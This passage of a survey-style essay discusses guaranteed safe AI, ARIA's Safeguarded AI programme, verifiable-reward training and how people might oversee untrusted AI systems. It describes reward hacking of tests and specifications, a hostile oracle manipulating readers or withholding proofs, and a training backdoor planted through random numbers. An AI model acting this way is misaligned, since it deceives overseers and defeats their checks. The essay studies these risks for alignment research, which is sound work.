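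Their plan begins with simple components such as sensors, memory and processors. Each would have a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers would then combine the components into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Proposed applications include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens.

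How hard the last of these is depends on what the proof has to show:

| Claim about the synthesizer | What a proof would need | What stays unproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It never makes a sequence on a fixed list | A correct program for comparing sequences, and hardware that nobody can bypass | That the list contains every dangerous sequence |
| It makes only sequences that a biosafety board has digitally signed | A correct program for checking signatures, and the same hardware | That the signature scheme is secure and the board makes no mistakes |
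| It makes only sequences that are harmless to people | A model of how any DNA sequence could affect a human body | That the model is right |

The programs for the first two claims resemble ones that people have already verified. The hardware is harder to verify, since the proof has to cover physical as well as digital attacks. Nobody has a suitable model for the third claim.

The critic Andrew Dickson asked how a buyer, even with a perfect proof, can know that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its own secret keys, so that an altered machine can no longer pass as genuine. This seems a better defence against a later intruder than against a dishonest manufacturer.

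### Whether science can supply the models

Dickson, whose objections Ammann's reply quotes at length, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. He compares the proposal with what engineers proved about Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. They had a guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. He adds that even complete rules would not be enough, because a proof would also need detailed data about the starting conditions, which nobody can collect for a human body.

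Steve Omohundro replies that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that engineers' models rest on it. He also denies that a proof has to simulate a system from an exact starting point, and gives the example of a weight on a spring. The spring pulls the weight back with a force of −kx, where x is its distance from the rest position and k is the stiffness of the spring. If m is the mass of the weight and v its velocity, Newton's second law gives:

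m · dv/dt = −kx

The energy of the system, ½mv² + ½kx², is constant because its rate of change is v(m · dv/dt + kx), and the two terms in the brackets cancel. If someone pulls the weight 2 centimetres from its rest position and lets go, all the energy is at first in the second term. The first term can never be negative, so the weight can never get more than 2 centimetres from its rest position. We can prove this for all time without calculating where the weight will be at any moment.

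The same proof works if we know only that the starting distance was at most 2 centimetres. It also holds if there is friction, which removes energy, but not if a passing lorry shakes the table. More generally, Ammann points out that a safety model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, knowing that the temperature stays below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a machine won't overheat.

For springs and dams, these replies answer the objection about starting conditions well. They help much less with biology, where no known quantity plays the role of energy and separates harmless DNA from harmful DNA. Knowing the laws that govern atoms doesn't provide a usable model of a body either. Dickson points out that simulating 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell took a leading research effort in 2022, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

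Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes the same criticism more bluntly. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing tool, and says he likes formal verification. But he thinks proving which DNA is safe for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark had in mind a machine that makes only DNA sequences from an approved list, and that they never proposed to determine automatically which DNA is safe. That design is sensible, but the more ambitious version the critics describe has a basis in the 2023 paper, which also discussed AI systems that would refuse to produce a biochemical design unless it was provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise describe a "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit.

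Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex by arguing that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans. They infer that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't follow, because the system needs to understand the world only well enough to find one plan that works, while a guarantee needs a model that covers every plan that might work. The system's model could also be a neural network that nobody can audit.

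### Models of people

People are even harder to model than cells. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI system's plan to be safe whichever behaviours people choose.

It is hard to choose which behaviors a model should allow. If the model for a self-driving car lets other drivers do anything, they can always cause a crash, and no car will pass verification. If the model allows only driving that obeys the traffic laws, a car may pass, but the guarantee doesn't cover drunk drivers. Engineers can look for a useful set of behaviors between these extremes because a car can only accelerate, brake and turn so fast.

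The corresponding limits for a conversation are unclear. In a comment on Ammann's reply, a reader asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A person might do almost anything after reading a persuasive message, so a verifier whose model allows for this would reject nearly every message. The verifier could instead accept only outputs such as Lean proofs, which a machine can check without anyone reading them. That would reduce the risk of manipulation but rule out most of what people use AI systems for.

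### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is over what supporters promised. Dickson takes them to promise a zero failure rate for complex systems in the physical world. Ammann objects that a guarantee can also be a proven upper bound on a probability, such as at most a 1 percent chance that a component overheats. A weaker kind of guarantee proves only that an estimate would approach a correct bound if the computer ran long enough. The 2024 definition of guaranteed safe AI includes all of these, so Dickson's reading fits Tegmark and Omohundro better than it fits Dalrymple and colleagues.

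Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will certainly succeed or would deal with every risk from AI. Hatfield-Dodds also wants research on a range of methods, including formal verification. Their positions are therefore closer to each other than to the claim that there is only one path.

Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann disagree more about whether a world model makes the problem easier. Hatfield-Dodds says it only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and asking what would stop them. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people examine them. She seems right about the dam, because a hydrologist can dispute the figure of 30 units without knowing anything about AI,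 but Hatfield-Dodds seems right about human psychology, because nobody can say what the corresponding figure would be.

Supporters find some encouragement in the history of bridge building. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. Omohundro suggests that an AI system could supply a Lean proof that its bridge follows the engineers' design rules. But engineers wrote those rules for people who also want the bridge to stand, so an AI system might find loopholes in them, as it might in a tax law.

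Ammann's example of a useful model is the simulation in which Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot. The designers couldn't easily model the soft rubber of the bat, so they approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified limit on its error, so the example shows that a rough model can be very useful, but not that it can provide a formal guarantee.

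A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". The commenter likes monitoring AI systems while they run, but says it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful when the guarantee depends on a model, because it can reveal that the model has failed. The remark is a fairer criticism of the name "guaranteed safe", which doesn't mention that the guarantee depends on a model.

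Hatfield-Dodds also argues that formal tools cannot reason usefully about the billions of numbers inside a modern AI model. Omohundro largely agrees, which is why he would check each proposed action instead. They differ on how far such checks could replace other safety work. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software, but expects people to keep using machine learning wherever it works better, which brings risks that the proofs don't cover. He adds that an AI system meant only as a tool becomes an agent as soon as someone repeatedly asks it for the next action and carries out the answer.

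Omohundro proposes that powerful systems accept only formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs. A checker could then block any solution that lacked a valid proof. The proposal works only if everyone who runs a powerful system uses the checker, because it could not block actions that bypass it.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to build tools for such guarantees. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and should end in late 2027. *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 programme thesis by the new director, Ammann, sets out the current plan. Ammann writes that the original thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying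 gatekeeper.

The programme changed course in November 2025. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple stopped the selection of a team to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper workflow. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought AI would gain many of the necessary abilities without the programme's help. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning AI models to the programme's tools for modelling and proof.

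Dalrymple also widened the purpose of those tools beyond the control of physical systems to include software, hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. It could protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use for signals once sent over dedicated wires.

Ammann's thesis adds a political reason for the new direction. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It aims to extend what she calls the scope and scale of verification. Scope is the range of systems that people can model, from ordinary software to systems with physical motion, chance and neural networks. Scale is how close the verified product gets to real use, from a single lemma to a large system that its owners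 keep updating while attackers probe it. For example, a verified firewall for a power grid would mainly increase scale, while a proof that the grid itself stays stable would increase scope.

For problems like the grid, the programme aims to use certificates that work like the spring's energy. AI systems would search for a suitable function where nobody could write one by hand, and a small checker would confirm that it had the right properties.

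The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple and Ammann say this is because AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous and results come faster in computing. Neither says that attempts at world models had failed, though critics could see the pivot as a retreat to software, where proofs already worked. The pivot also supports part of Ammann's case, since AI improved faster than the programme expected. That improvement should make proofs easier to find, but it is weak evidence that AI can supply accurate models of cells or societies. The thesis still cites DARPA's helicopter trials, rather than a result of its own, to show that verified systems can withstand attack.

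An appendix lists systems the programme would eventually like to model, from cryptographic libraries and operating-system kernels to medical devices, aircraft, electricity grids, vaccine supply chains, epidemics and the climate. The thesis also acknowledges several problems that the critics raised. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Her list of open problems includes how to show that a proof belongs to the system in question and how to choose specifications that the people affected would accept.

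She says that verifiers of scientific models may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. A checker might then confirm that the parts of a climate model don't contradict one another, but the model could still predict the wrong temperature.

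## Whether oversight should steer AI work toward formalizable domains

ARIA's programme turned first to software, where proofs already worked. If people can check only some of a superhuman AI system's outputs, perhaps they should take the same approach to oversight as a whole and ask the system mainly for those. People who favour this have different policies in mind, and an objection to one may not apply to another.

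### Three proposals

Suppose a hospital has an AI system that can draw up rotas, write control software for drug pumps and advise on pay talks with the nurses' union.

| Proposal | Who holds it | What it means at the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the most capable systems only tasks with checkable outputs | Omohundro; Dalrymple's original plan for a verifying gatekeeper came close | The system draws up rotas and writes pump software, with certificates. People handle the pay talks, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems |
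| Require a proof wherever one is possible | Tegmark and Omohundro, who would also block some actions that have no proof | The system does all three jobs, but the hospital rejects any rota or pump software that comes without a certificate |
| Invest in tools that make more outputs checkable | Dalrymple and Ammann at ARIA; Hatfield-Dodds, as one part of a larger portfolio | The system does all three jobs under no new rule, and someone pays for better ways to specify what a pump should do |

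The first proposal gives up the most, because the hospital loses superhuman advice on everything informal. The second gives up less but is vaguer. Once a specification exists, a proof of almost any correct program is possible in principle, so whoever enforces the rule must decide how much effort is too much. A strict reading would have delayed the Rust version of Bun, which Sumner merged without such a proof.

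The third proposal forbids nothing, so it is easy to adopt but can't stop anyone from relying on unchecked advice. ARIA plans to release its tools as open source. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their next models on tasks such as verifying a firewall, and that the improved models will make the tools more useful.

### How training already steers

Developers already steer AI systems toward checkable work because they can train on it more easily. As Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, a language model first learns to imitate text by predicting the next piece. A reasoning model then attempts problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to good results. When a program can score the attempts, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

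Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 42, and three of them end in 42. A program gives those three a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.375. One common training method then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and the steps in the others less likely, with a weight of 0.375. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems of the right difficulty, but nobody has to read the attempts.

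Lean can also supply the reward, giving 1 for a proof that its kernel accepts and 0 for anything else. No comparable program can score advice on pay talks. Developers can train on people's ratings, but the model then learns to give advice that people rate highly, which may not be the advice that works.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), turns this into a general claim. His "verifier's law" holds that a task becomes easier to train AI on in proportion to its verifiability, and that AI will master every solvable task whose solutions are easy to check. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable. According to Wei, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size has all five. The table compares it with a Lean proof and with a diet, his example of something that is easy to propose and slow to check:

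| Property | Packing hexagons | Proving a given theorem in Lean | Recommending a diet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Yes | Partly, since people may weigh health against enjoyment |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | Usually | No, it takes years |
| A computer can check many solutions at once | Yes | Yes | No, each diet needs its own trial |
| The check tracks quality closely | Yes | Yes | No, because people differ and don't keep to diets |
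| Solutions are easy to rank | Yes, smaller is better | No, a proof passes or fails | Yes, given a measure of health |

Wei says that developers can make up for a missing fifth property by averaging pass-or-fail rewards over many attempts.

The law is a rule of thumb, since nobody has a unit for verifiability. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. But as he notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular, so these benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI might have succeeded or failed. The second half of the law is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that an unsolved task was impossible. Cryptographers rely on the existence of tasks that are easy to check but that no attacker can solve in practice.

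Even so, other researchers have reached similar conclusions from experience. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI can learn to do well. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he adds that a system needs to be able to start again after each attempt and make many attempts. A hospital's pay talks, for example, don't meet these conditions because the hospital can't restart them.

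Wei and Karpathy use "verifiable" to cover much more than a proof can establish. Most automatic scores come from answer keys and test suites, so training pushes AI toward work that a program can score. Only some of that work has certificates, so a rule favouring proofs would push in a slightly different direction from the one developers already take.

Wei also describes how people can make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key lets anyone mark answers to a hard mathematics problem, and good test cases make a program similarly easy to check. The third proposal extends this idea to specifications and proof tools.

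### Two rejected papers

If training favours work that a program can score, AI systems should be noticeably worse at work that needs judgement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data reaching a model for tables has changed in character.

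An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors scored one paper 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in to patch a bug in the agents' software framework, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

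The research judgement was much worse. The agents began with ideas like the authors' own early ones, then dropped them after tests on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. They spent less than half of their model budget. One agent tried six kinds of detector, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours and wrote a paper claiming that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The agent had treated its failure to find a detector as evidence for a universal claim, which would have needed a proof or a far more thorough search.

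By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which agents outperformed experts on automatically scored AI research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. This contrast is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but weaker evidence of how long the gap will last. The study covered only two questions. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already settled on their own approaches. Some of the core team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, as they disclose. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, but stronger models have come out since.

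When a machine crashed, the agent found out immediately and could try something else, but the environment gave no such feedback when a dataset was too small to settle the question. The gap was also not between formal and informal work, since nobody proved that the agents' code was correct.

Some evidence suggests that developers can narrow the gap without a checker. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026), small models write many answers to the same question, and a program selects an answer without being given the correct one. It picks the answer where the model was least uncertain about what to write next during the final stretch. The program measures this uncertainty as entropy, which is about 0.33 if the model gives two possible continuations probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and about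 0.69 if it gives them 50 percent each.

On mathematics, science and coding questions, this method worked about as well as choosing the most common answer. It improved the choice of engineering designs by 20 percent over a single attempt. A related method that used experts' marking criteria to guide the model improved answers to difficult medical questions by up to 26.5 percent. So progress isn't confined to tasks that are easy to check. But a model can be confident and wrong, and the researchers could measure their gains only because someone had already supplied reference designs and marking criteria. Giannone and colleagues also acknowledge that extra computation has produced the largest gains where answers are easy to check.

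### Accepting work from a system nobody trusts

The main argument for steering is that people can accept a checked output without trusting the system that produced it. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* explores how far this argument holds in a dialogue about an AI system that may be hostile and far cleverer than its users. Alice first suggests sealing the system in a chamber on the Moon and having it only answer questions. Bob replies that it could still manipulate whoever reads the answers. When she limits the answers to a few bits, such as which of two policies is better, he objects that even those could steer people toward a future the system prefers.

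Alice finally limits the system to proving theorems chosen in advance from the standard axioms of set theory. The proofs go to a verifier that outputs a single 0 or 1. She then destroys the verifier with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work.

This arrangement is much stricter than ordinary proof checking, because people choose the theorem and nobody reads the proof. The Riemann proof met the first condition, but mathematicians are now studying it closely. They have no reason to expect anything harmful in it, though a hostile system could choose among many valid proofs based on how the text would affect readers.

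A system can also mislead people by withholding proofs. Suppose researchers ask for proofs of twenty theorems that bear on two competing designs for an AI system. The proofs it returns are all valid, but nearly all favour the first design. The researchers might conclude that the first design is better, although the system may have found the other proofs and withheld them. The proof checker protects them from accepting a false theorem, but not from making this inference. The argument for steering is therefore sound when people rely only on what each accepted proof establishes, but much weaker when they base decisions on which proofs they received.

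### Checkers that are hard to game

A second argument concerns training. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to pass them without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a program that stores the right outputs for twenty test lists will pass all twenty tests but can't sort any other list, so no one can prove that it sorts every list. Dalrymple told ARIA that feedback from a proof kernel is much harder to hack for this reason.

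This is a real advantage, but it shifts the risk to the specification, whose flaws a model can learn to exploit. A model trained against a postcondition that requires only sorted output will soon learn to return an empty list. Errors like this can survive careful filtering, as they did in AUXSPEC's files. Training may also reward a model for finding bugs in the checker, so developers should score proofs with the same care that the Lean community applies to results it doesn't trust. The advantage is probably largest when people independent of the model write the specifications and correct them as soon as they find an exploit.

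Not every system games a weaker measure. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that referees would judge the papers, then checked the code and logs for cheating and found no significant reward hacking. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when the experiments didn't support them. Two papers are too few to show that such honesty is typical, but they illustrate that honestly reported work can still be poor.

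### Stronger defences, and correct outputs that do harm

Verified software also makes attacks harder, whoever carries them out. If a firewall like the one ARIA has in mind is proven to handle every possible message safely, the proof covers messages that no human attacker would have thought of. This makes the work valuable in its own right, as well as easier to oversee. Attackers will turn to whatever the proof doesn't cover, such as hardware timing or an employee with a password.

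But successful attacks are also easy to check. Breaking into computers is an excellent training task by Wei's criteria, so a policy that favours checkable work in general would favour attackers as well as defenders. Similarly, if an AI factors the number behind a bank's private key, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the two factors, and whoever receives them can impersonate the bank.

Supporters can reply that nobody has to grant every checkable request. The hospital's rule could allow pump software and forbid exploits. That is sensible, but forbidding exploits requires a judgement about what people will do with an output, which the checker can't make. Proving that an output will do no harm would require the kind of world model that nobody has yet built for people or cells. The first proposal therefore needs a second test, for consequences, which are hardest to foresee for the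 very systems the proposal is meant to cover.

### Decisions that no theorem settles

In the provability dialogue, Bob next says that Alice's system may be safe but is now useless. She suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and he asks how that would save the world. Yudkowsky has in mind a "pivotal achievement", a single step large enough to protect everyone from hostile AI that others might build. Bob says that such a system would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but his own field, the theory of how to build safe AI, by only a week or a month. Most of the work there is thinking of the right theorem, and researchers almost never know exactly what they want to prove.

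If Alice lets the system suggest the theorems, the system becomes useful again, but Bob then worries that it will hide a flaw that lets it take control. Yudkowsky makes the general claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that no output is both possible for people to check and enough, once checked, to save the world.

The Riemann proof has since appeared, and Bob's question about it is still fair. But he sets a demanding standard by asking for a single decisive step. Someone who thinks that risk falls through many smaller improvements, such as fewer security holes in power grids and safer drug pumps, has good reason to want checkable work even if none of it is decisive. Bob would call this contributing one more thing to a big pool. The strength of his objection therefore depends on whether one uncontrolled system would be fatal whatever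 else people did. If it would be, verified software helps mainly by buying time.

The objection has a more ordinary form that doesn't depend on this question. A hospital has to agree on pay, and a city has to decide on its congestion charge. Under the first proposal, they would have to do so without advice from the best AI system. That is a real loss if the advice is good. But if the advice is more persuasive than sound, and nobody can tell, the hospital may do better without it. The case for the first proposal depends largely on how likely that is, which a checker can't determine.

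### What success at measured goals can displace

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worries about a slower failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). People can pursue an easily measured goal by trial and error. For example, a campaign can test many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. But if the goal is to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the society he wants, nobody can score the attempts. Machine learning widens the gap between these two kinds of goals because it can search through far more strategies for the measurable one. Police forces could become very good at reducing reported crime without necessarily preventing crime. Christiano expects that as institutions come to depend on such systems, people will lose their ability to steer toward what they care about but can't measure.

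Proofs avoid part of this problem. Reported crime is a stand-in for crime, whereas a proof that a pump never exceeds its set dose is about the dose itself, provided that the specification and the model of the pump are right. But across tasks, goals that can be certified can still displace goals that can't. For example, a hospital might get a weekly rota with a certificate that no other rota needs less overtime, but no certificate that the night team works well together. Managers who have to defend their decisions may start to rely on the certificate, and in time they may accept rotas that break up good teams to save an hour of overtime.

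Training already favours work that a program can score, so this drift may occur even if overseers do nothing. This is a weak reason to avoid proofs, but a good reason not to let certified results displace other evidence. An overseer who encourages checkable work should also fund review of the parts that have no certificate, for example by paying experienced nurses to check the rotas.

### What developers can sell

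Developers also have commercial reasons to reject the first proposal. People pay AI companies for advice, drafts, conversation and research help, most of which has no certificate. A company that sold only proofs would lose these customers to competitors. Hatfield-Dodds therefore says that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive.

A law that applied to every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage within one country, but not between countries. It would also be hard to draft. If it covered everything a model wrote, it would probably have banned the informal work that led Alpöge and Claude to the Riemann proof. If it covered only final outputs, users could get unchecked advice by calling the advice a step toward a proof.

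Limits by subject are more practical, and developers already set some. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. But that limit concerns the danger of the work and has little to do with whether people can check it.

The second proposal fits the market better, at least where customers lose money when software fails, and the third fits it best. Developers who want to automate profitable work need ways to tell good results from bad ones, so Carlsmith expects them to put a lot of effort into the problem (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, 2025). But much of this effort may go into better scores instead of better proofs, since a score is often enough to sell a product.

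### Steering alignment research

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, is a test case for all three proposals. Several researchers want to hand much of this research to AI, because it may have to move quickly if AI starts to speed up its own development. If the results came with certificates, they could delegate it without trusting the systems that produced them.

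Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it. They judge what he calls "number-go-up" research by whether a clear measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was interesting, a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they can do little except think about the claims, and their record of reaching agreement is poor. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can judge by experiments or formal methods. He would then use large amounts of this automated research to improve methods for judging the rest, for instance by testing ways of detecting AI systems that secretly work against their users.

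This is a moderate form of steering. It changes the order of the work without ruling anything out, and it counts experiments as well as proofs. A policy that accepted only proofs would cover little of the field, as Bob's remark about thinking of the right theorem suggests. Carlsmith's broader category covers much more, but experiments protect against a deceptive system less well than proofs do.

The two rejected papers suggest that his boundary is also harder to draw than it looks, because ordinary experiments need some of the judgement that makes conceptual research hard to automate. Both papers were empirical AI research, which he would class as normal science. The agents could run the experiments, but they couldn't judge which data would settle the question or when to start again.

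In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticize a plan that resembles Carlsmith's. The plan starts by having AI agents do empirical work, such as writing code and designing evaluations, after people have confirmed that the agents are not pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even with honest agents, the plan could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but catastrophically wrong, because alignment research includes many "fuzzy tasks" that are hard to supervise. For example, if an assessment depends on twenty judgements, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is only about 36 percent. A proof assistant could confirm that the conclusion follows from the judgements, but that would not make any of them more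 reliable.

Steering AI work toward formalizable domains could also favor capabilities research over alignment research. In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader points out that capabilities research can always fall back on objective measures, ultimately even revenue, whereas alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Developers can try again if they fail to make a system more capable, but they may not get a second chance after an alignment failure. The reader concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment. If so, a general preference for checkable work would speed up capabilities research, making it harder for alignment research to keep pace.

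### Whether judging is easier than doing

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, is more hopeful in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, and told 80,000 Hours that this includes alignment research. People could then let AI systems produce most of the research and concentrate on judging it. He would discard any research that people couldn't rigorously evaluate, so his plan also steers AI work, but it relies on human judgement instead of a proof checker.

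His evidence includes problems in NP and football matches, which most spectators can follow although few could play in them. For research, he cites a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77 percent of their decisions.

Kirgis and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from NeurIPS's experiments, stressing that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. Both statements can be true. Suppose two committees each accept 25 papers out of 100, and 13 of these are the same. Then each committee accepts 12 papers that the other rejects, nearly half of its total, and both reject 63. They agree on 76 papers, compared with about 62 if they had chosen at random. Reviewing was therefore better than chance, but a developer who submitted many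 AI-written papers could expect some poor ones to be accepted.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects to the principle itself in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. The usual examples come from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

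In the comments, a critic replies that a customer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. A customer who asks for a program that stops and gets one that nobody can follow can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Like the second proposal, this makes the producer responsible for supplying work that others can check. Someone else in the discussion replies that this underestimates a producer who is trying to deceive the customer, because such a producer will look for work that seems clear but isn't. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

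The critic answers that people can usually recognize a flaw once someone points it out. The critic found that even laypeople could quickly see the tricks in entries to a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, once the tricks were explained. If this holds more widely, one AI system can search for flaws in another's work and people can confirm what it finds. Another commenter objects that such a search never ends, because finding and fixing flaws one at a time doesn't prove that none are left.

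Much of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of claim as one. Saying that code has a flaw is a witness claim, which is often easy to judge once the flaw is shown. Saying that it has no flaw is a universal claim, and judging that without a proof can be harder than writing the code. Leike's principle works well for witness claims, while Wentworth's objection applies to universal ones. Leike acknowledges that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to judge, and gives the example of a system that plants a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the training code.

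The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS study fit this pattern. They noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised, including the hand-picked data, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But that reviewer mostly rated the papers weak rejects, while the experts considered them clear rejects, and it mixed the serious faults with minor ones. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Since neither paper was good, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the stricter AI reviewers recognized quality or would have rejected any paper.

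The two main options for overseeing work that remains informal are debate and human review with AI assistance. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending it. In assisted review, which Leike discusses in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a person judges the work while an AI system points out possible faults.
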